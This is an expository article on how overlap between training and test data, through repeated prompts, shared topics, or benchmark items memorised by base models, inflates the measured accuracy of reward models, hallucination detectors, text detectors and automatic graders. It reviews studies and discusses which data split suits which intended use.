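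| Model | RewardBench, original data | RewardBench, cleaned data | RewardBench 2, original data | RewardBench 2, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

Cleaning raised scores in the reasoning category, which contains the mathematics and coding prompts, by 0.5 and 2.0 points. If the shared prompts had inflated the original scores, reasoning scores should have fallen more than those in any other category. Removing every flagged pair, not just those from Magpie Ultra, gave nearly the same results. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, though changes of half a point could also be chance.

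Results on the new benchmark show no sign of inflated scores either. The original models did slightly better than the cleaned ones on its new prompts, where they should have lost any advantage that familiar prompts gave them on RewardBench.

One reason may be that the shared prompts came with different responses. Neither Lambert's script nor Skywork's statistics compare responses, so there is no direct measurement of this. But identical responses are unlikely, because Llama 3.1 405B wrote five responses to each Magpie Ultra prompt, from which another reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst, while RewardBench takes its pairs from other datasets. The response ArmoRM scored highest also wasn't necessarily correct, so a training pair didn't reliably reveal the right answer to the question. The pairs used to train Singh and colleagues' judges did.

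*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased WildChat messages. Most of the rest came from an existing safety dataset, and the researchers wrote about 100 themselves. They sorted the WildChat prompts by quality and subject, with classifiers and by hand, and made sure that none overlapped with twenty widely used language model evaluations. They did not compare them with the data people use to train reward models. Unreleased messages are unlikely to appear word for word in that data, but WildChat users reuse templates so often that some of these messages probably have near-duplicates in the released part of WildChat.

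### A test that doesn't need the training data

All these checks need the training data, which developers often keep private. Skywork didn't release the data for its second series of reward models, and its best model in that series beat earlier models by wide margins on several benchmarks. In July 2025, Zhilin Wang tested that model indirectly with JudgeBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect responses.

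The test used JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions. Their prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Zhilin Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters in the responses. Each response still stated its answer elsewhere, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy (%) | After the deletion (%) | Drop (points) |
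|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, second series, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second series, less data | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, second series | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original 80,000 pairs | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned pairs | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The best model lost more than twice as much as any other and fell below the version trained on less data. This suggests it had adapted to the format of the JudgeBench prompts, perhaps because its training data contained those prompts or close variants.

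There are only 154 questions, though, so a drop of 13.6 points is a net loss of 21, compared with seven to nine for the other models. The model could also have learned the format from other data with the same instruction, or come to rely on the repeated letters as a clear statement of the final answer. Zhilin Wang concludes only that the model may have trained on benchmark data.

### How common near-duplicates are

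Many of the prompts sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, are repeats. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average and by 26.5% in the worst month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and counting prompts with very similar embeddings raised this to 9%. Holding out the most recent month of data would therefore not guarantee that its queries are new.

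Older question-answering datasets had even more overlap. Lewis and colleagues took 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets in which no two questions were worded identically, and looked for training questions that were paraphrases with the same answer. They found one for 32.5% of the test questions from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

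ELI5 was filtered to remove similar questions by comparing their words, with more weight on rare ones. This achieved little, since annotators still found a paraphrase for 81% of validation questions. The exact figure is uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately on what counts as a paraphrase.

### How much near-duplicates affect scores

In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, question-answering models did far better on test questions that had a paraphrase in the training data. On Natural Questions, BART, a model that answered without looking anything up, got 67.6% of these questions right, but only 0.8% of the questions whose answers never appeared in training. Its overall score of 26.5% was no better than the 26.7% from copying the answer to the most similar training question.

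Comparing repeated items with new ones exaggerates the effect of the overlap, as in Gupta's study of purchase records. Here, the reason is that questions people ask repeatedly also tend to be easier. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a paper on a model that understands and produces speech, removed test prompts that also appeared in the model's training data, and scores fell for most of the systems it compared, not just for its own. The paper suggests that the removed prompts were common factual questions that most systems could answer. Lewis and colleagues' results for BART are still too extreme for difficulty alone to explain.

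Krishna and colleagues found that their ELI5 system's answers scored almost the same on questions with a paraphrase in the training data (24.3) as on the others (24.8), measured by word overlap with reference answers. But copying a random training answer also scores fairly well on this measure, so it would be hard to detect an improvement. The system's top search result was correct for 14.0% of the questions with a paraphrase and 5.3% of those without, although there were only 53 without. Krishna and colleagues suggest that developers find paraphrases automatically and have people check them, or hold out entire subjects.

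Fröbe and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on search engines. They found that 69% to 76% of the topics in three test collections had near-duplicates among the training queries. They then trained five ranking models on data with and without near-duplicates of the test topics, and measured the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

With near-duplicates in the training data, scores rose in nine of the 15 combinations of model and collection and fell in six, for an average gain of about 0.01. Five changes were statistically significant, including two falls. The gain shrank as near-duplicates became a smaller and more realistic share of the training data. Fröbe and colleagues call these results reassuring but still recommend avoiding the overlap, because even small changes sometimes altered which model ranked higher. On one collection, near-duplicates raised a model's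 score from 0.194 to 0.214, moving it ahead of a rival at 0.201.

The effect is small partly because this score, like within-query AUROC, compares documents only within each query, so knowing a query's difficulty doesn't help. The training queries also came with different documents from those in the test collections. The result is therefore weak evidence about hallucination detectors or safety judges whose scores are pooled across queries, where near-duplicate prompts can reveal the base rate.

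### Queries the base model has already seen

Grouping every near-duplicate prompt still wouldn't remove overlap with the pre-training data of the language model underlying the evaluator.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models by giving them a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then letting them continue writing past the answer. Some went on to write other test questions and their answers, none of which were in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The study counted only complete matches, not paraphrases, so the true exposure could be higher.

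When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

The coding prompts in RewardBench come from HumanEval problems. A reward model built on ERNIE could therefore recognise correct solutions to them from memory, even if its preference data contained no HumanEval problem in any wording.

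## How does a shared topic leak information when no prompt repeats?

Training and test queries usually cover the same subjects, even after a developer has grouped every near-duplicate prompt. *Topic leakage* is leakage through these shared subjects when no query repeats. An evaluator can learn which outcomes are common in a topic and apply that to new queries on the topic, much as it can learn a query's base rate and apply it to new responses.

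### What a topic can give away

Hallucination rates differ between topics. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), annotators checked 800 responses from real conversations with language models and found hallucinations in 31.4% of all responses, but in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers. An evaluator could therefore beat chance by flagging every answer to a mathematics question, much as Seo and colleagues' question-only classifier seems to have used differences between domains. The rates for single topics are rough, because the conversations cover 24 topics, with an average of about 33 responses each.

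A detector can also use a topic's vocabulary or format as a proxy for the label. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a contest on detecting machine-written text, reports that every generated recipe in its data had numbered steps and no human recipe did. A detector that learns this cue will do well on new recipes from the same dataset, but the cue is little help on news or poetry. Cleaning the data lowered the measured score from 92.67 to 89.67.

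The third route is recurring people, places and facts. If a language model confuses two scientists in answering one question, it may well confuse them in answering another. An evaluator that has learned to rate answers about those two scientists as likely wrong can be right about an answer even when the question was not in its training data.

### An evaluator that knows only the topic

Suppose a dataset has ten topics with 100 queries each, and one response per query. In five topics, 80% of the responses are bad, and in the other five, 20% are. An evaluator can recognise the topic but can't judge responses, so it gives each response the most common label in its topic.

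Under a query-level split with 80% of queries in training, the evaluator trains on about 80 labelled examples from each topic, enough to learn the topic's usual label. By predicting that label, it gets 80% of the test queries right, even though none of them appeared in training. If the developer holds out whole topics instead, the evaluator has no labelled examples from the test topics and can only guess.

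| Test queries | Accuracy | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New queries, familiar topics | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| New queries, new topics | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column compares only responses from the same topic, so it reveals this evaluator's reliance on topic even when the topics appeared in training. Within-query AUROC reveals reliance on memorized queries in the same way.

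The topic accounts for part of the query effect. If p_t is the base rate of topic t, then

Var(p_q) = Var(p_t) + the average variance of p_q within a topic.

Knowing the topic can therefore never be more informative than knowing the query's own base rate. But topic base rates are much easier to learn, because the evaluator needs ten numbers instead of a thousand, so a model too small to memorise queries can still memorise topics.

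Holding out one topic at a time can push the score below chance, just as holding out one row can. If the developer removes a mostly bad topic from the example, most of the remaining topics are mostly good, so an evaluator that defaults to the most common training label will be right only 20% of the time.

### Hallucination detectors that recognise the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case similar to this example. The paper examines ReDeEP, a leading hallucination detector that uses a language model's internal states, on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied source material. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. A task is broader than a topic, but it can leak information about the label in the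 same way.

The table shows ReDeEP's AUROC in per cent for responses by three language models.

| Language model | Data to text | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 39.5 | 63.6 | 57.7 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 66.8 | 65.0 | 53.4 | 81.8 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 50.8 | 59.7 | 55.9 | 75.3 |

In every row, the combined score is higher than the score on any single task because the tasks have very different base rates of hallucination. Hallucinations appeared in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text responses, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

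Dubanowska and colleagues then tried a rule that labels every data-to-text response hallucinated and every other response sound. Its AUROC was 71.2%, compared with 73.2% and 74.6% for ReDeEP's two versions and 70.4% and 71.4% for two trained probes. The published figures imply that the rule flags 54.4% of the hallucinated test responses and 12.1% of the sound ones. For a yes/no rule with those rates, the AUROC is ½(1 + 0.544 − 0.121).

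Prompts for the data-to-text task contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the language model's activations recognised this task perfectly. A detector could therefore use the activations to identify the task, but this result doesn't show that ReDeEP does so. A plain linear probe for hallucinations still had some skill within individual tasks, with an AUROC of 64% to 69%, compared with 79.5% for all tasks together.

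After training or tuning on RAGTruth, all the detectors scored poorly on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, with results between 48% and 55%. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, the scores were also poor, mostly between 45% and 60%. But the same detectors scored only 50% to 71% on the task they were trained on, so their performance had little room to drop.

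*PARALLAX* (2026) uses a more general version of the simple rule. It compares each hallucination detector with a baseline that uses only an embedding of the text, and treats a difference of less than 5 points as a sign that the detector may add nothing.

### Questions about the same people

A person can act as a very narrow topic. In ScientistQA, the dataset Tong and colleagues used to compare random and grouped splits, a language model must choose which of two scientists fits a description. Their main results use only questions where a separate test showed that the model knew the relevant facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, that left 1,077 questions in 335 groups of people, or about three questions per group.

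The random split puts no question in both the training and test sets, but the same people appear in both. Holding out people instead of questions lowered the AUROC of a neural network that reads hidden states from 90.4% to 76.5%. The AUROC of Tong and colleagues' own keyword-removal detector fell only from 91.7% to 90.8%. They call the problem entity-level leakage and suggest that the network learned regularities about particular people.

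Tong and colleagues warn that part of the drop could come from using cross-validation only for the people-based scores. Cross-validation combines scores from five separately trained classifiers, and if those classifiers score on different scales, the combined AUROC falls even without leakage. The network's higher score on the random split can't be due to more training data, because that split used 70% of the questions for training and cross-validation used about 80%. The paper's text gives the network's lower score as 73.0%, which would make the drop larger.

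Tong and colleagues also trained detectors on ScientistQA and tested them, unchanged, on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Their own detector scored 93.1%, while a hidden-state detector of the same type as the network scored 67.7% and two others scored 60.6% and 47.1%. Their detector did slightly better on the new subjects than on scientists, which they attribute to many of the new subjects being famous. Changing the topic can therefore make a test easier as well as harder.

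### Topics with different labels can still overlap

Holding out topics works only if the topics really differ. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) studied what happens when they don't. Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. The argument also applies to evaluators of generated text, because in both cases a developer wants a classifier to work on new subjects and relies on topic labels to keep old subjects out of the test.

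Their data are fan fiction stories based on books, shows and games, with about 4,000 source works and 50,000 authors. Researchers usually treat each source work as a separate topic, so a split can put *X-Men: Evolution* in training and *X-Men: The Movie* in test, or *Batman* in training and *DC Superheroes* in test. These topics have different labels but share characters and much of their vocabulary.

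Sawatphol and colleagues proposed a method, HITS, that picks a smaller set of dissimilar topics before the split:

1. Turn every text into a vector with Sentence-BERT, and average the vectors in each topic.
2. Start with the topic that has the lowest average cosine similarity to all the others.
3. For each remaining topic i, list its similarities S_i to the topics chosen so far, and compute a leakage score l_i = mean(S_i) × max(S_i).
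4. Add the topic with the lowest score, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m topics. Discard the rest.

The leakage score includes the maximum similarity to penalize a topic that closely matches just one of the chosen topics. Suppose nine topics are already in the set. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.95 to one of them and 0.75 to each of the other eight, while candidate B has a similarity of 0.80 to all nine. A has the lower mean similarity (0.77 against 0.80) but the higher leakage score (0.73 against 0.64), so the method chooses B.

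They compared one HITS set of 70 topics with five random sets of 70. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on each set, with different topics in each fold. One of the five methods they tested, TopicFit, was deliberately designed to exploit topic. It masks the most frequent words, such as "the" and "and", so it has to rely mainly on content words. The table gives the average of four performance measures, in per cent.

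| Method | Random topics | Dissimilar topics | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams (compares short runs of letters) | 92.7 | 92.6 | 0.1 |
| PPM (uses text compression) | 92.6 | 91.3 | 1.3 |
| LUAR (a fine-tuned transformer) | 88.9 | 88.7 | 0.2 |
| TopicFit | 87.4 | 85.2 | 2.2 |
| O2D2 (a neural network) | 67.1 | 64.8 | 2.3 |

The drops for TopicFit and PPM were statistically significant. O2D2's drop was just as large, but its scores varied by 6 to 8 points between folds. The pattern fits the theory, since the method built to rely on topic lost more than the two whose scores hardly changed. However, the effects are small.

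TopicFit still scored 85.2% on dissimilar topics, possibly because it compares the content words of the two texts in a pair. This works on any topic, including new ones, if two texts by one author share a subject more often than texts by different authors. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) describes this problem and tests harder cases in which different speakers discuss the same topic. HITS controls the similarity between training and test topics, not between the two texts in a pair.

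Sawatphol and colleagues also checked whether the same methods ranked highest in every fold, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The average was 0.92 with dissimilar topics (the HITS set) and 0.86 with random ones, where the five sets ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. In a ranking of five methods, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.1, so the difference of 0.06 is about half a swap. The swaps still changed which method came first. Character n-grams had the best average rank in the HITS set, but PPM beat them in two of the random sets.

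The gain in stability depends on the settings. It held for 50 to 90 topics but disappeared at 100, where the correlation was 0.84, although the topics were hardly more similar than at 90. Replacing Sentence-BERT with an older topic model, LDA, cut the correlation to 0.65, well below that of the random sets. Merging each unselected topic with its nearest selected one, which keeps all the data, gave a correlation of 0.89. HITS also requires topic labels and enough topics to discard most of them.

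Topic remains a problem in later authorship research. *AuthBench* (2026), a large multilingual benchmark, warns that some leakage may remain despite its filtering, and that language, genre and text length are still correlated in its data. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measures the contribution of topic directly by asking Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to name an author of each of 34 recent research papers. The model succeeded for 12% of the papers when it had only five keywords and was asked who works on the subject, for 53% with the title and abstract, and for 76% with the full text. Much of what looks like recognition of a writing style could therefore be knowledge of who works on which topics.

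### Measuring the overlap

An early way to measure how much training and test data have in common comes from Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*. For each test item, they find the most similar training item and average these best matches:

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i max_j sim(test_i, train_j).

Here n is the number of test items, and sim is the cosine similarity between counts of words, or of two- or three-word sequences, after removing very common words.

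In AIMed, a dataset for finding statements that two proteins interact, random folds had an overlap between training and test data of 97% for single words and 73% for three-word runs. Keeping all rows from a document in the same fold reduced the overlap to 67% and 21%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 13 to 14 points for three models. For example, the language model BioBERT fell from 77.9 to 64.4.

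Not all of that drop comes from a shared topic. A sentence that mentions several proteins produces several rows that differ only in the pair of proteins they mark, so random folds also put near-identical texts in both training and test data.

Elangovan and colleagues also sorted the test items of four other datasets by similarity to their closest match in the training data, then compared the least similar quarter with the most similar. F1 rose from 75.4 to 85.9 for finding gene names and from 91.3 to 97.3 for chemical names. Performance hardly changed for the sentiment of film reviews, and accuracy fell as similarity rose for classifying articles about protein interactions. They suggest that a different mix of labels caused that fall.

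Counting words can mislead too. The measure gives "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" a similarity of 100%, although the verdicts are opposite.

### Text detectors and essay scorers on new topics

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector of machine-written text works on a new topic. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a dataset with 27 text generators, and tested it on the tenth. They did this for each domain in turn, with the same generators throughout.

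Average AUROC was 93.4% on the unseen domains, compared with 98.2% in the ordinary test. AUROC on individual unseen domains ranged from 82.5% for news summaries to 98.7% for online debates. The drop was much larger at a threshold where 1% of human texts are wrongly flagged, where the detector caught 58.8% of machine texts, down from 80.1%. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts from unseen domains a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written.

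These results are consistent because AUROC depends only on how the texts' scores are ordered. If a new domain raises the scores of all its texts, machine texts can still rank above human ones while most of the human texts score above the old threshold. The two test settings differ in more than topic, since MAGE's domains also differ in format and the ordinary test used a different sample of the data.

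In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a detector trained on other material wrongly flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions (17%) as machine-written. These false alarms depend only on the human texts, so they can't have been affected by the test's use of a different generator for the machine-written texts. A new domain can also change which method does best. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), tree-based models were the most accurate within one collection of texts, but linear models performed more consistently on others.

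Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues (2026), in *AI Generated Text Detection*, split their data by topic after random splits gave suspiciously high accuracy, even for a simple model based on word frequencies. They assigned five topics to training, eight to validation and seven to test. The simple model was 99.2% accurate on its training data and 82.9% accurate on the test topics, where always answering "human" would have scored 73%. They don't report the random-split accuracy, so we can't tell how much the shared topics had raised it.

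Their results also show how much accuracy depends on the choice of topics. DistilBERT, a small transformer, scored about 95% on the validation topics and 88.1% on the test topics, though neither set appeared in training. Choosing the model version with the highest validation accuracy may explain some of this gap, but a score from seven topics is bound to be imprecise.

In automated essay scoring, the topic and the query are the same thing, because hundreds of essays may answer one writing prompt. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) criticises an earlier study in which two models, fine-tuned on 3,192 essays, reached an agreement of 0.81 with human scores, where 1 is perfect. The test essays answered the same eight prompts as the training essays, so the result doesn't show how well the models would score essays on new prompts. The newer study trains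 its scorer on two prompts from outside that set. *Activations as Features* (2025) notes that essay scorers often fail on new prompts, but found that simple linear probes on a language model's activations did well on them.

### When is shared subject matter fair?

Topic similarity has no natural cut-off. Even when split by document, the AIMed folds had a word overlap of 67%, because all the texts are about proteins. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the acceptable level depends on the data and the task. They add that large and varied training data will resemble the test data more, and that memorising isn't necessarily a fault if the training data covers enough of what the model will handle in use.

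As with shared queries, whether a shared topic counts as leakage depends on what the score is used to claim. Suppose a hallucination detector learns that answers to mathematics questions are often wrong. If it will keep receiving those questions in the same proportion, it can legitimately use this pattern, and a test on new topics would underestimate its performance. But the pattern inflates the score if the developer claims that the detector works on any subject.

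A link between topic and label must also hold where the evaluator is used. On RAGTruth, 46% of LLaMA-2 7B's summaries contained hallucinations, but only 22% of LLaMA-3 8B's did. An evaluator that had learned the first rate would overestimate hallucinations in the newer model's summaries, even though the task is the same. Some links exist only in the dataset, such as the one between numbered steps and generated recipes. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) counts real differences between human and machine style as legitimate evidence, but never such by-products of data collection. It warns that even the real differences can reverse in a new setting.

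Leakage also differs from distribution shift, which is a real difference between the training data and the data an evaluator is later used on. Shift changes the evaluator's performance, not just the estimate of it. A lower score on new topics could have either cause. The evaluator may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works, or its real skill may depend on subject knowledge, just as a good marker of chemistry essays might be a poor marker of law essays. The new topics may also be harder.

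Comparing responses within familiar topics helps separate these explanations, because the topic hasn't shifted. ReDeEP's developers had tuned it on RAGTruth, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain its low scores within each task. Most of its combined score must have come from differences between tasks. By contrast, Shen and colleagues' detector still ranked texts well within most unseen domains, so its many false alarms came mainly from a shift in the level of its scores. Combining the original detector with ten labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the share of machine texts caught from 58.8% to 69.0%.

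A developer can also remove the link between topic and label from the data. *CG-Probes* (2026) trains probes to grade patients' questions on three scales. A probe could do this from the topic alone, because questions about liver metastases and questions about parking get very different grades. The study therefore pairs each question with a higher-graded variant on the same topic, so the topic no longer reveals the grade. It also puts each cluster of topics in only one part of the split. If a probe trained on such pairs still does worse on new topics, the reason can't be that it had relied on each topic's usual grades.

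## Is holding out whole queries always the right test?

A test is informative when its items differ from the training data in the same ways as the items the evaluator will score in use. Holding out whole queries is the right test if the evaluator will score responses to new queries of the same kind as the training queries. It is too strict if the evaluator will only score new responses to the training queries, and too easy if the users, subjects or language models will also be new.

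### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, state this principle as a theorem. Cross-validation tests a model on each fold of the data after training it on the rest. The resulting average squared error is unbiased if each fold and its training data have the same joint distribution as the future data and the training data in actual use. The rows can be correlated, provided that future rows will be correlated with the training data in the same way.

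If future rows come from clusters that are already in the training data, random cross-validation is therefore valid. If they come from new clusters, it is biased. For models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, Rabinowicz and Rosset derive a correction. When the new clusters are independent of the old ones, it is

corrected error = cross-validation error + (2/n) tr(H Cov(y, y)),

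where n is the number of rows, H contains the weights and Cov(y, y) is the covariance matrix of the labels.

In the earlier worked example, queries had base rates of 90% or 10%, and an evaluator that copied the label of one other response to the same query was wrong 18% of the time. Two labels from the same query have a covariance of Var(p_q) = 0.4² = 0.16, and each prediction gives one such label a weight of 1. The correction is therefore 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, which raises the error to 50%, the same as copying a label from an unrelated query.

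Most evaluators are neural networks, for which no such formula exists, so developers have to change the split instead. The theory still helps them choose the unit to split by. Rabinowicz and Rosset also consider new small clusters inside known large ones, which are like new queries on known topics. In this case, the correction removes only the correlation due to the small clusters, so the right test is a query-level split with the same topics on both sides. Neither the theorem nor the correction covers future data from a different distribution, such as a new domain.

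### New responses to known queries

An exam board that reuses a fixed set of questions can collect marked answers to all of them before it starts using its automatic grader, so a test on unseen questions would measure an ability the board doesn't need. The same is true of a laboratory that tests every new model on the same benchmark prompts and wants a judge for the responses. Singh and colleagues' judges did better on questions they had trained on, and this laboratory would still have that advantage when it used its judge on new models.

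A random row-level split still doesn't quite match either use, because the exam board will receive answers from new students and the laboratory will receive responses from new models. A better test holds out all the answers by some students, or all the responses by some models, and leaves every question in training.

Often an evaluator will see a mixture of known and new queries. If a share s of the queries in use also appear in the training data, its expected accuracy is

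s × (accuracy on known queries) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on new queries).

In the worked example, the evaluator that memorised base rates scored 90% on known queries and 50% on new ones. If 20% of queries in use were known (s = 20%), it would score 58%, well below its score on a row-level split but above its score on a query-level split. Holding out the most recent part of a usage log gives roughly the right mixture of known and new queries, because repeated queries recur at their natural rate.

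### One contest, three kinds of test

Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) ran a contest, *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, that measured these differences directly. Nine teams built systems that compared short student answers with a reference answer. Eight entered the most detailed version of the task, in which systems gave each answer one of five labels, such as "correct" or "contradictory". One dataset had 56 questions about basic electricity, and the other had 197 questions from 15 areas of science.

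The organisers made three kinds of test set. For "unseen answers", they set aside random answers to each training question. For "unseen questions", they held back every answer to some randomly chosen questions. For "unseen domains", they held back three whole areas of science. All the test sets for a dataset share a training set, so, unlike in a comparison of two splits, differences in training data can't explain the results.

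The table shows F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the five labels and weighted by each label's frequency. One team, ETS, entered two very different systems.

| System | Electricity, unseen answers | Electricity, unseen questions | Science, unseen answers | Science, unseen questions | Science, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, second system | 70.5 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| ETS, first system | 55.2 | 54.7 | 53.5 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
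| CoMeT | 67.5 | 44.5 | 59.8 | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| SoftCardinality | 55.8 | 45.0 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| Word-overlap baseline | 48.3 | 46.3 | 43.5 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Most common label | 22.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 23.9 | 24.9 |

On the science data, ETS's second system beat its first by 9 points on unseen answers but lost by 13 on unseen questions, where it did worse than simple word overlap. The second system is therefore the better choice for an exam board with fixed questions, but not for a publisher that keeps writing new ones. CoMeT was also strong on unseen answers, but on unseen domains it did no better than always giving the most common label.

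The word-overlap baseline scored only 3 points lower on unseen questions than on unseen answers. This suggests that the new questions weren't much harder in themselves, and that the systems with large drops had relied on having seen the questions.

Moving from new questions to new domains made less difference, and the median score even rose from 39.7 to 42.2. But the unseen-questions test had only 733 answers, or about 13 questions at the dataset's average of about 55 answers each, so its questions could easily have been harder by chance than those in the new-domains test.

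The size of the drop also depends on the number of labels. On the science data, the best score was 13 points lower on unseen questions than on unseen answers when there were five labels, but only 3 points lower when there were two (correct or incorrect). Individual systems could lose much more than the best scores suggest, as CoMeT did with two labels, falling from 76.8 to 57.9.

A 2026 contest on grading German answers, part of the BEA workshop on educational applications, again had separate tracks for unseen answers and unseen questions. In the unseen-answers track, developers could use models built for a single question. *ASLAN at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2* (2026) compares these models with general ones. In *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues (2026) had a language model write grading prompts based on training examples.

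IWM (2026), a German research institute, reports that its team came first on both unseen answers and unseen questions, which no system did on the science data in 2013. These rankings don't show that the gap between scores on the two tracks has closed. Wizwand's *2 way classification*, an online leaderboard, lists top agreement scores of 0.674 for unseen answers and 0.49 for unseen questions, where 1 is perfect. The leaderboard doesn't list the method behind the second score, so the two may come from different systems.

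Language models can also grade without training on marked answers. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 72B the question, reference answer and grading rules from the 2013 science dataset, with no fine-tuning. The choice of split can't inflate such a grader's score because it has no training questions, although its pre-training data may have included this public dataset.

### The dispute over patients

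Researchers in clinical machine learning had a similar argument in 2017 about whether to hold out whole patients. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued that a program for diagnosing new patients must be tested on people who are not in its training data.

In one hypothetical example, a model predicts whether each of four people has Parkinson's disease from their walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have the disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. If a researcher splits the records at random, accuracy is 100%, because each person's speed identifies them and their diagnosis is already in the training data. If the researcher holds out whole people, accuracy is about 50%.

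Saeb and colleagues then tested the two splits on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities. When they split the data by record, the classifier got about 2% of activities wrong, even with data from only two people. When they split it by person, it got 27% wrong with two people and 7–9% wrong with all 30. Each person did all six activities, so knowing the person didn't reveal the activity. The classifier may have learned how each person moves, just as Singh and colleagues' judges may have learned the answer to each question.

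They also ran a simulation, which let them compare both estimates with the true error on ten new artificial patients. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record greatly underestimated it, especially with few patients. Of the 62 published studies they reviewed, 28 had split by record. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in the others, although the studies tackled different problems.

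*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains an objection by Little, a comment by Varoquaux and a reply from Saeb's group. Little proposed a model in which each record comes from a randomly chosen person and has values typical of that person. Under this model, the records cluster by person but are still independent and identically distributed, so a random split is valid, while holding out a person gives the test set a different distribution from the training set. In speech recordings from a Parkinson's study, Little found this mismatch for every person on the feature examined, and almost no correlation between a person's successive records.

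This argument works if future records will come from the same people. But it doesn't apply to new patients, because one person's records can vary independently around that person's average. Similarly, two labels from the same query have a covariance of Var(p_q) even if the response effects e_qk are independent. A low correlation between successive records doesn't rule out this shared component. A future patient will differ from the training patients just as a held-out patient does, so the mismatch is part of what the test should measure. Varoquaux likewise concludes that the split should depend on the intended use, with whole people held out for diagnosing new patients and later measurements held out for predicting the course of a known patient's illness.

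Little's warning about underfitting is stronger. Holding out a person can remove a pattern the classifier needs, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. In the walking-speed example, which has only four people, a classifier that copies the diagnosis of the person with the closest speed gets all four wrong, because everyone's nearest neighbour has the opposite diagnosis. If speed had nothing to do with the disease, the same classifier would be right about half the time on new patients. With hundreds of queries, holding out a few has much less effect.

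Little also points out that holding out people leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the sick ones, a classifier can succeed by detecting age. Shared topics cause the same problem in a query-level split. Little recommends trying both splits and, if they disagree, finding and fixing the confound. This check is useful, but until the confound is fixed, only the split that matches the intended use gives a relevant score.

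Saeb and colleagues reply that a held-out person can stand in for a future patient if the study recruited people at random from the target population. They add that a random split of a small dataset would let a program "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length. They concede that even splitting by person can give optimistic results if developers keep adjusting their model on the same data.

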